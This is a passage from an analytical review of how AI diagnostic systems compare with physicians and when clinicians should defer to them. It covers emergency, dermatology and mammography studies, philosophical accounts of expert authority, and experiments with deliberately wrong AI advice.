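|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
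| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the two doctors for 42 and 38. By admission, o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, which was less than the gap between the two doctors. All three did better with more information, but the admission notes also contained other doctors' conclusions, so a reader who simply agreed with the ward team would probably have scored well.

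To keep the graders from knowing who had written each list, software reduced every answer to a plain ranking of at most five diagnoses and spelled out the abbreviations, since a model's formatting would have identified it. An emergency physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error. When the graders had to guess the source, one chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of lists and the other for 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, but the grader who guessed more often identified the source correctly for 15.2% of lists. If this figure and the 83.6% both refer to all the lists, more than nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right. The correctly identified lists are probably too few to account for the lead at triage. The graders' disagreement is a larger source of noise, as they gave the same score only 54% of the time.

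KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient in the study who had a pulmonary embolism and got worse after initially improving. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study and one of its two graders, told KIOS that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

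Getting more diagnoses right does not guarantee catching more of the dangerous ones. In a separate set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each list included at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees.

### MIRA and the price of extra tests

MIRA, the agent that works inside a copy of an electronic record system, had to collect information itself. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how researchers turned real emergency cases into virtual patients that answered from the documented histories. MIRA and the physicians had the same tools and over 85,000 possible actions.

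Researchers tested MIRA on 574 cases covering eight diagnoses and compared it with physicians on 311 of them. MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, and the physicians' was 78.1%. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel had six physicians, while *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports ten. Either panel is small enough that a few weak or strong doctors could noticeably shift the result.

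In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), outside expert Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield attributes most of MIRA's lead over doctors to conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. MIRA and the doctors both did worst on pneumonia and urinary infections, where the gap between them was also smallest. These are two of the most common reasons for emergency visits, so MIRA's lead would probably be smaller with an ordinary mix of patients. Another outside expert, Midhun Parakkal Unni, notes that the underlying models may have been trained on published papers that used the same hospital database.

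According to Xing, MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, which could explain some of its accuracy. Extra tests do no harm in a simulation, but on a ward they take time and can start a search for a disease the patient doesn't have. The normal range for a blood test typically covers 95% of healthy people, so ten independent tests on a healthy person would give at least one abnormal result 40% of the time, and twenty would 64% of the time. A score that ignores these drawbacks favours whichever side orders more tests, in this case MIRA.

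However, software can be more accurate than doctors without ordering more tests. IBTimes UK reports a comparison on 325 emergency cases in which MAI-DxO reached 80.3% accuracy and the doctors 46.8%, while its tests cost an estimated third to half as much as theirs. Its designers had built in a check on costs.

### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google's AMIE is an LLM-based system that interviews patients by text. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises its main tests with actors playing patients. Across 159 scenarios, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 78% of cases and in its top three in 90%, while 20 primary care physicians did so in 66% and 76%. A later version, which could also interpret skin photographs, electrocardiograms and clinical documents, had the correct diagnosis in its top three 80% of the time, against 68% for physicians. In both studies the doctors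 had to consult by typing, which was unfamiliar to them and left them without much of what they would normally see and hear. This clearly favours AMIE, though nobody has measured by how much.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched for safety problems. Ninety-eight of them then saw a clinician. Eight weeks later, three internists determined the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, with it in the top three in 75% and first in 56%.

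Evaluators then compared AMIE's lists with the clinicians' without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in quality, whereas AMIE had led doctors by 12 to 14 points in the simulations. They rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and more cost-effective. Here the clinicians could, as in normal practice, talk to the patient, order tests, look up the medical record and, at in-person visits, carry out an examination, while AMIE had only the chat.

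The clinicians may also have benefited from receiving AMIE's transcript, including its list of diagnoses, before the appointment, since some of them may have borrowed from it. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, however, the clinician had not had a chance to read it. Access to the list could also have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often depended on the clinician's own judgement. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE was partly being compared with itself. With 98 patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference in either direction.

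Real patients were probably harder for AMIE to diagnose than actors. AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its top three for 75% of patients in the clinic, compared with 90% of cases in the first study with actors, even though the clinic version ran on a much newer model. The cases differed between the studies, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much harder real patients were. The clinic study excluded emergencies, mental health problems and patients with more than one main complaint.

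### Results from newer models

All the systems described so far run on models from 2025 or earlier. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including some from the second half of 2026, on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and recorded a diagnosis. GPT-4o, one of the models behind MIRA, was right in 66.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4%, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 both reached 90.7%. No doctors took the test, so the results don't show how far ahead of doctors the newer models are. They suggest that results from 2024 models understate what software can now do.

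The same models rarely completed the whole assessment. The clinicians who wrote the cases had specified what the model must do, typically asking four questions and taking five actions. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, met every requirement in 29.4% of cases. It covered about 90% of the questions but completed all the required actions in only 44% of cases. This is a strict standard, and nobody knows how many doctors would meet it. The shortfall could still matter in practice. A model that diagnosed muscle strain in every patient with the early symptoms of the woman with chest pain would usually be right, but without the examination and the D-dimer it would miss her embolism.

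Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested doctors as well as AI systems on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish, with a simulated patient that answered by text. The middle column shows how often the leading diagnosis matched the intended one. The right-hand column also counts matches with an alternative that the case writers considered acceptable.

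| | Intended diagnosis | Intended or acceptable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% |

Every model beat the doctors on the stricter count, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini did slightly worse than they did on the looser one. The doctors' leading diagnosis was therefore usually reasonable even when it was not the one the authors had in mind, so the stricter count probably exaggerates the models' advantage.

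The study comes from the company behind Doctorina, a medical AI product that scored 82.0% and 97.3%. Reviewers could see which answers came from doctors and which from software. The company had little reason to favor rival models, but the doctors' scores are open to doubt. Each doctor worked through 30 cases in one session of about six hours, by text and without reference material. Nkansah and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but worse results for AI than for expert physicians. The meta-analysis rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias.

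### Notes, healthy patients and shared mistakes

In an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman points out that clinicians had already gathered everything o1 read in the Boston emergency test. He considers LLMs very good at combining information that a physician has selected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but poor at the rest of the work, such as examining patients and phoning other people. If the nurse had noted the chest pain patient's swollen calf, o1 could have used that finding as well as any doctor, but the nurse's examination would not have counted in the comparison. The test therefore favours o1 if it is judged as a replacement for the doctor, but is fair if o1 is judged as a second reader of the notes, which is the use Rodman has in mind.

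Models also differ in how well they gather information. When Fang and colleagues let models question the patient and order tests instead of giving them a summary of the history, GPT-5.4's score rose by 12.9 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4 Pro's fell by 34.5. GPT-5.4's gain may come partly from test results that were not in the summary.

Patients with nothing seriously wrong are missing from the Boston and MIRA comparisons. Every Boston patient was ill enough for admission, and every MIRA case had one of eight definite diagnoses. Many emergency patients with chest pain never receive a more specific diagnosis, and sending them home safely is a large part of an emergency doctor's job. A score that counts only whether the correct disease is on the list does not penalise false alarms, so it favours whichever side lists serious diseases more readily, and these studies don't establish whether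 that is the machines or the doctors.

Total scores also do not show how often machines and doctors make the same mistakes. In the Polish study, the four general models and Doctorina all missed the intended diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases. In seven of those eight, every doctor who saw the case missed it too, so following any of the machines would not have corrected the doctors' mistakes. Some of these cases may have had a debatable answer. At least one of the general models was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong.

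## When deferring to a machine makes the decision better

A doctor who always adopts the answers of a more accurate machine will be right more often than she was alone, but she will get wrong the cases that only she would have got right. She could do better still by choosing when to defer, if there are enough of those cases and she can recognise them. The overall scores of doctors and machines don't show whether she can recognise those cases.

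### Four kinds of case

Suppose a clinician makes an initial diagnosis alone, then sees the machine's diagnosis and gives a final answer. The case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the clinician's initial diagnosis was right and whether the machine's was.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | Both right: she should keep her answer | Only the clinician right: she should keep her answer |
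| Clinician wrong | Only the machine right: she should switch | Neither right: switching doesn't help |

Relative AI reliance is how often a clinician switches to the machine's answer when only the machine is right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when only she is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both rates alongside a cruder measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of all initial disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer. A high switch fraction may be good or bad, depending on how often the machine was right, whereas both relative rates should be as close to 100% as possible. Someone who always follows the machine has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, and someone who ignores it has the reverse.

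The clinician's final answer is right if both were right, if only the machine was right and she switched, or if only she was right and she kept her answer. These possibilities don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

assisted accuracy = P(both right) + P(only the machine right) × relative AI reliance + P(only the clinician right) × relative self-reliance

Her accuracy without the machine is P(both right) + P(only the clinician right). Subtracting this gives her gain from using it:

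gain = P(only the machine right) × relative AI reliance − P(only the clinician right) × (1 − relative self-reliance)

The machine therefore helps her if the errors she corrects outnumber the right answers she abandons. It is harder for her to improve on the machine, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call complementarity. For that, the machine's errors that she avoids must outnumber the correct answers that she rejects:

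P(only the clinician right) × relative self-reliance > P(only the machine right) × (1 − relative AI reliance)

The formula for assisted accuracy assumes that the clinician never abandons an answer that she and the machine both gave, and that a case they both got wrong stays wrong. The second assumption may fail when the machine gives a long list of diagnoses, because the list can remind her of a disease that neither of them had put first. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad.

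Another assumption is that her first answer is the one she would have reached with no machine available. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such independent step, and that people who do commit to an answer may anchor on it. Finally, the two rates are specific to a particular machine and set of cases. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on a highly accurate system and too little on a weaker one, so a better model may also change how clinicians behave.

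### Forty-six physicians and CORA

Chanda and colleagues measured all of this for CORA, their dermatology system that looks up documents and cites them. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis or treatment, giving 736 decisions in total. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

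The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The four cells below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 64.3% | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 23.2% | 110 |
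| Only the physician right | 48 | 6.5% | 31 |
| Neither right | 44 | 6.0% | 0 |

Relative AI reliance was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and relative self-reliance was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. The formula gives

64.3% + (23.2% × 0.643) + (6.5% × 0.646) = 83.4%

The actual figure was 82.6%. The difference comes from six decisions in which the physician and CORA had both chosen the right answer and the physician then changed to a wrong one. The formula does not allow for such changes.

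By the same arithmetic, physicians would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had copied every one of CORA's answers, and 94.0% of the time if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it. They did much better with CORA than alone, but worse than if they had simply copied it. To match CORA while keeping the same 31 right answers of their own, they would have had to accept its correction in 140 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, instead of 110.

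They were not switching at random, though. In the 219 decisions where either they or CORA was right, but not both, they gave up their own answer 127 times. If they had chosen those 127 at random, the formula would give about 80.5% instead of 83.4%. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to do as well as they would have by always following CORA, which was right in 171 of the 219. This is why Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a tool by accuracy alone. A change to the software can raise accuracy just by making people follow it more often, without helping them notice its mistakes.

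Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to a clinic. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from looking at a question twice. They used only questions for which CORA had found enough material, which probably raised its accuracy. The physicians also received no feedback, so they could not learn that CORA was right seven times in eight. If they had known, they might have deferred more.

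However, the version they used ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model. GPT-5 with the same retrieval scored 93.0% on the 2,207 questions from which Chanda and colleagues drew their sample, and GPT-5 is now well behind the best models. A perfect human check could add only seven percentage points to that score, and every correct answer the human overrode would reduce the gain.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

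Physicians changed their answers more often when they judged that at least one of the sources CORA displayed supported its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 8 of 23 decisions (34.8%) if they saw a supporting source and in 23 of 25 (92.0%) if they saw none. When only CORA was right, physicians switched to its answer in 76.9% of decisions if a source seemed to support it and in 34.0% if none did.

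The figures on wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad sources. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already sure the answer was wrong may have been less willing to accept that the sources supported it. Their ratings could therefore be a result of their doubt about the answer rather than its cause.

A rough check using the published counts suggests that following CORA only when a source appeared to support it would have given an accuracy of 84.1%, slightly better than the physicians managed but below the 87.5% from copying CORA every time. When only one of CORA and the physician was right, it was CORA in 121 of 144 decisions (84%) with apparent support and in 50 of 75 (67%) without it. Missing support was therefore a reason to trust CORA less, but even then CORA was right twice as often as the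 physician.

In this study, physicians erred more often by rejecting good advice from CORA than by following bad advice. They ended up wrong in 61 decisions where only CORA had been right, and abandoned a right answer in 17 where CORA had been wrong. The balance can be very different in experiments where researchers plant wrong advice much more often. Wrong answers with plausible sources are still worrying, because a doctor who checks the citation may feel that she has done her duty.

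### Why the most accurate policy may not be the best

Counting correct diagnoses gives a missed embolism the same weight as a missed muscle strain. Suppose a doctor suspects embolism in 100 patients with chest pain, while the machine diagnoses muscle strain in all of them and is right about 90. Suppose also, as in the test threshold example, that treatment saves 20 in 100 people who have an embolism and kills 1 in 100 who don't.

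| | Diagnoses right | Deaths that the other policy would have avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor defers and treats nobody for embolism | 90 of 100 | 2 |
| Doctor overrules the machine and treats everybody | 10 of 100 | 0.9 |

Deferring gives far more correct diagnoses and about twice as many avoidable deaths. On these figures, the machine would have to be right in more than 95% of such disputes before deferring cost fewer lives. (Scanning the patients first would probably be better than either policy.)

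The same calculation favours deference in the reverse case, when the machine suggests embolism and the doctor thinks it is a strain. Acting on the suggestion then saves lives overall, even if it is right only once in 20 times. A doctor may therefore have good reason to accept a machine's warnings readily and be more cautious about its reassurances, as long as false alarms don't take up too much of her attention or too much scanner time.

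A machine's average accuracy can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose a machine is right about 98% of common cases and 50% of unusual ones, and one case in six is unusual. Its average accuracy is 90%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds would reach 95% by deferring only on the common ones, but she has to be able to tell them apart. Chanda and colleagues cite 2025 research in which language models failed to identify which of their answers deserved distrust, although newer models may be better at it.

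A machine is less likely than usual to be right when the physician disagrees with it. CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, but in only 65% to 78% of those where its answer differed from the physician's. (The range is wide because the published counts don't show how often the two chose different wrong answers.) The physician was right in about 20% of these disputes, so CORA was still the more likely to be right. But a doctor who applied its average accuracy to a disputed case would trust it too much.

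Deferring can't correct a mistake that the doctor and the machine both make, like those in the Polish study. Of the 44 CORA decisions in which both began with a wrong answer, none ended with the right one. If they give the same wrong answer, their agreement may even make the doctor surer of it. This is a particular risk if a language model has been influenced by her suspicion in the notes.

The clinician may also have information that the machine lacks, such as the state of the patient's legs. Philosophers who write about expert authority disagree about what she should do with that information.

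### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose a machine calculates probabilities correctly and has a better diagnostic record than the doctor. Someone has entered the fast pulse of the woman with chest pain, but not her swollen calf. Using the invented figures from the Bayes example, the machine ranks pneumonia first at 51% and embolism last at 13%. The doctor has seen the calf and believes the woman has an embolism.

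The case for adopting the machine's view goes back to Joseph Raz's work on political authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His best-known argument, which Lackey (2018) quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, concerns track records. Suppose you are wrong more often than an authority, and you make up your own mind first and then give the authority's view some extra weight. Your error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where you end up agreeing with it, but stays as high as before in the cases where you still disagree. You can do as well as the authority only if you let its judgement replace your own every time.

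*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) applies the idea to belief. An authority's belief becomes a reason that replaces a person's other reasons instead of joining them. The person still remembers the other reasons but no longer weighs them. This is justified if the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone. Zagzebski had human authorities in mind, including religious ones. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the same position for AI systems and rejects it.

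The CORA results fit Raz's argument well. In decisions where only the physician or only the machine was right, physicians kept their own answer 92 times and were right in only 31 of them. But Raz assumes that there is "no other relevant information", and in the case of the woman with chest pain, the doctor knows about the calf and the machine doesn't. If the doctor sets that finding aside and adopts the machine's view, she will believe the woman has pneumonia only because nobody typed the finding in.

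Zagzebski allows that an authority can lose its standing. If your physician told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you could conclude that the physician was no guide to your health. The doctor could likewise conclude that the machine is no authority on a patient when it hasn't been given the main finding. Lackey objects that you can reach such a conclusion only by weighing what the authority says against your other evidence, which Zagzebski's account was supposed to rule out. This seems right, since a doctor who has to check each case for missing information still has to do much of that weighing.

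The harm from replacement also depends on what the machine displays. A 13% chance of embolism is far above the threshold of about 0.5% in the earlier example, so a doctor who fully accepted the machine's probabilities would still order a scan. She might not order one if the screen showed only "pneumonia".

### Treating the machine as one more piece of evidence

Lackey thinks we should always treat an expert as an advisor, whose word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. This works very well in the disputed case, where the doctor starts from the machine's 13%, adds what she knows about the calf, and arrives at 69%. Neither her evidence nor the machine's would have been enough on its own to reach that figure.

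But weighing can go wrong if the doctor doesn't know which findings the machine has already used. If a nurse had entered the calf finding, the doctor would count it twice and be falsely certain, as in the earlier example. Lange describes the opposite mistake, in which people assume that a successful system already accounts for their reasons when it doesn't. Software could prevent both mistakes by listing the findings it used.

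Lackey also argues that some policies beat always following an authority, such as following it except when one knows it is wrong, or except when its claim is highly doubtful. An exception for knowledge can only help, since nobody can know something false. An exception for doubt helps only if the doubts are well founded, and among the physicians who held out against CORA, they mostly weren't. A doctor using this exception therefore needs some idea of how often her doubts have been right. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* takes the more flexible position that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

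Lange turns the idea of weighing into a rule. A person should defer by default to a system that is demonstrably more reliable, and withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

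The calf finding meets the last condition, so the doctor should not simply accept the diagnosis of pneumonia. If the machine's input had included the calf finding and she had only a feeling to add, she should defer under the rule, unless she was about as reliable as the machine. The rule is easier to apply than a general instruction to weigh everything, because she can check whether a finding is in the record. Lange thinks that few current systems warrant this default trust, though some narrow imaging tools come close.

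A doctor who defers to an accurate source may still be unable to explain the diagnosis, as one of Lackey's examples shows. An oncologist, Matilda, is off duty when her patient's test results arrive. A very competent colleague reads them and tells her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this correct diagnosis on to the patient. Lackey argues that she should not have asserted it as an expert, because she could not answer questions about it. A doctor who tells the woman with chest pain that she has pneumonia, relying only on the software's diagnosis, is in the same position, because the doctor could not tell her why it couldn't be a clot.

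### Calling in a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a third approach, the "rule of disagreement", in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. The physician in charge makes a diagnosis first. If the machine's diagnosis matches hers, nothing more needs to happen. If it contradicts hers, she must get a second opinion from another physician.

Doctors who disagree can exchange arguments, and so persuade each other or discover which test they need. Kempt and Nagel argue that a machine can't take part in this. Methods for explaining its output mostly reveal correlations, which the doctor must interpret with her own assumptions. She can't refute the machine's diagnosis, yet she can't responsibly ignore it. They compare her to a doctor whose trusted colleague gives a contrary opinion and dies before the two can discuss it. They think she shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's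 diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

Language models have weakened part of this argument since 2021, because a doctor can now raise an objection with the software and get a reply. But the reply may not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. Language models don't affect Kempt and Nagel's point about who can answer for a mistake, because it concerns responsibility rather than accuracy.

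For the woman with chest pain, the rule works if the second doctor examines her. A colleague who only reads the record will miss the problem with her calf, as the machine did. A scan would settle the question more reliably than another opinion, so the rule is more useful for disputes that no available test can resolve.

Judging roughly from the CORA figures, the rule would require a second doctor in 30% to 36% of decisions, which is how often the physician and CORA disagreed. Where exactly one of the two was right, the physician's final answer was correct 64% of the time and CORA's 78%. If second doctors were no better at settling these disagreements than the first ones, the rule would produce more wrong answers than always accepting CORA's answer. They may well be better, because they have no earlier answer to defend, but the study didn't test this because its physicians worked alone. Kempt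 and Nagel make an exception for places with no doctors, where they think the need for care outweighs the risk of misdiagnosis.

The rule also doesn't catch mistakes that the doctor and the machine share, because the inquiry ends when they agree. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object that a doctor has the same burden of proof when agreeing with a machine as when disagreeing with it. In the CORA study, up to 9% of the initial agreements could have been on a wrong answer.

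Agreement between a doctor and a machine makes a diagnosis more credible only if the doctor reached her own first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that physicians may look at the machine's diagnosis and then work backwards to one that fits. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, together with an appeal to professional ethics. A busy doctor could still enter the first diagnosis that comes to mind to see the machine's answer.

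## Experiments in which the machine's advice is wrong

An accurate system gives researchers few chances to see how doctors handle bad advice. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physician had started with the right answer in only 48 of those. Many researchers therefore write false advice, present it to clinicians as a machine's, and count how often the clinicians follow it. In most of these experiments, they follow it often. It is harder to tell how many of their mistakes the advice caused, because clinicians also make mistakes on their own, sometimes the same ones as in the advice.

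Suppose software wrongly reports that the woman with chest pain has a muscle strain, and 60 of 100 doctors agree. If 20 would have given that answer without the software, it misled roughly 40 of them, but if 55 would have, it misled only about five. An experiment can tell these cases apart only if it also measures how doctors answer without the advice, and some of the best-known experiments did not.

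### Mislabelled mammograms

The most dramatic figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide the patient's next step. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

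| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the most experienced group of radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

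Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with unaided reading, so the gaps don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, right suggestions raised that by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the figures are reversed. Still, it is hard to believe that trained radiologists would get four in five of these images wrong without help, so the suggestions almost certainly misled many of them.

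The radiologists also rejected good advice. If their accuracy on images with correct suggestions was the same for the 28 such images in the second set of 40, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of the set correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given the inexperienced radiologists a higher score, 70%, even though three in ten suggestions were wrong.

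AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent mammography experiment that used a commercial tool's own mistakes. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases alone, then again with the tool six weeks later. The team deliberately included 14 cases in which the tool had missed a cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

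On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. This is much better evidence of over-reliance than a comparison of right and wrong suggestions, because the same readers had found most of these cancers unaided. However, everyone read the images alone first, so the order may also have had some effect. On the harmless cases the tool had marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false alarms did not mislead readers on balance and may even have helped them.

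One possible reason is that the tool gave each marked region a suspicion score out of 100 and displayed everything that scored 10 or more. On one normal mammogram, its three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on that image without the tool, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, they could also have been reassured when the tool did not mark a real cancer. Software that lists several causes of chest pain but leaves out embolism could falsely reassure a doctor in the same way.

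The readers' eye movements changed little. On the missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. This difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing.

### Biased models and their explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured unaided performance first and found a smaller effect. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant was to see two cases without AI and six with it. A standard model supplied the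 predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased supplied them for the other three. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one such biased model, which rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points with the biased one. On these figures, the biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it, so a hospital would have been better off without software that behaved like the standard model in fewer than about 80% of cases and like the biased model in the rest.

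Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which gave them a fair chance to notice the bias. When the model was relying on a patient's age, for example, the heatmap could highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This was 2.3 points less than the fall in the group without heatmaps (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped a little, but they did not undo most of the harm.

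Sarah Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to tell them. A doctor who sees a highlighted rib has to work out that the model should have used the lung instead, and then decide how far to discount its answer. Other kinds of explanation might make the problem worse, since CORA's physicians abandoned right answers more often when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

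### Physicians who had taken a course in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so they should have been unusually well prepared for a model's mistakes. In mid-2025, each physician worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, conventional reference material, or neither. One group received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

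Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unmodified advice averaged 84.9% and the group given advice with errors averaged 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14.0 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups performed equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points in the overall score and 29 points in the leading diagnosis. The effect on physicians who read the false advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

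Part of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group missed, rather than harm from bad advice. The comparison group could consult GPT-4o's unmodified advice, and no group worked without a model. If physicians would have scored 80% alone, for example, good advice added about five points and the mixture of good and bad advice took away about seven. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's later test of another remedy.

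### Outcomes that contradict the machine

In a written case, a doctor can check the advice only against the case and what she already knows. In practice she also sees what happens to her patients, and might learn from this that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. The experiments concern treatment rather than diagnosis, but the physicians also had to decide whether to believe what a machine reported about a patient.

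Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

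| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
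| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians came away believing that the labels meant something. In the second they also believed in a useless drug.

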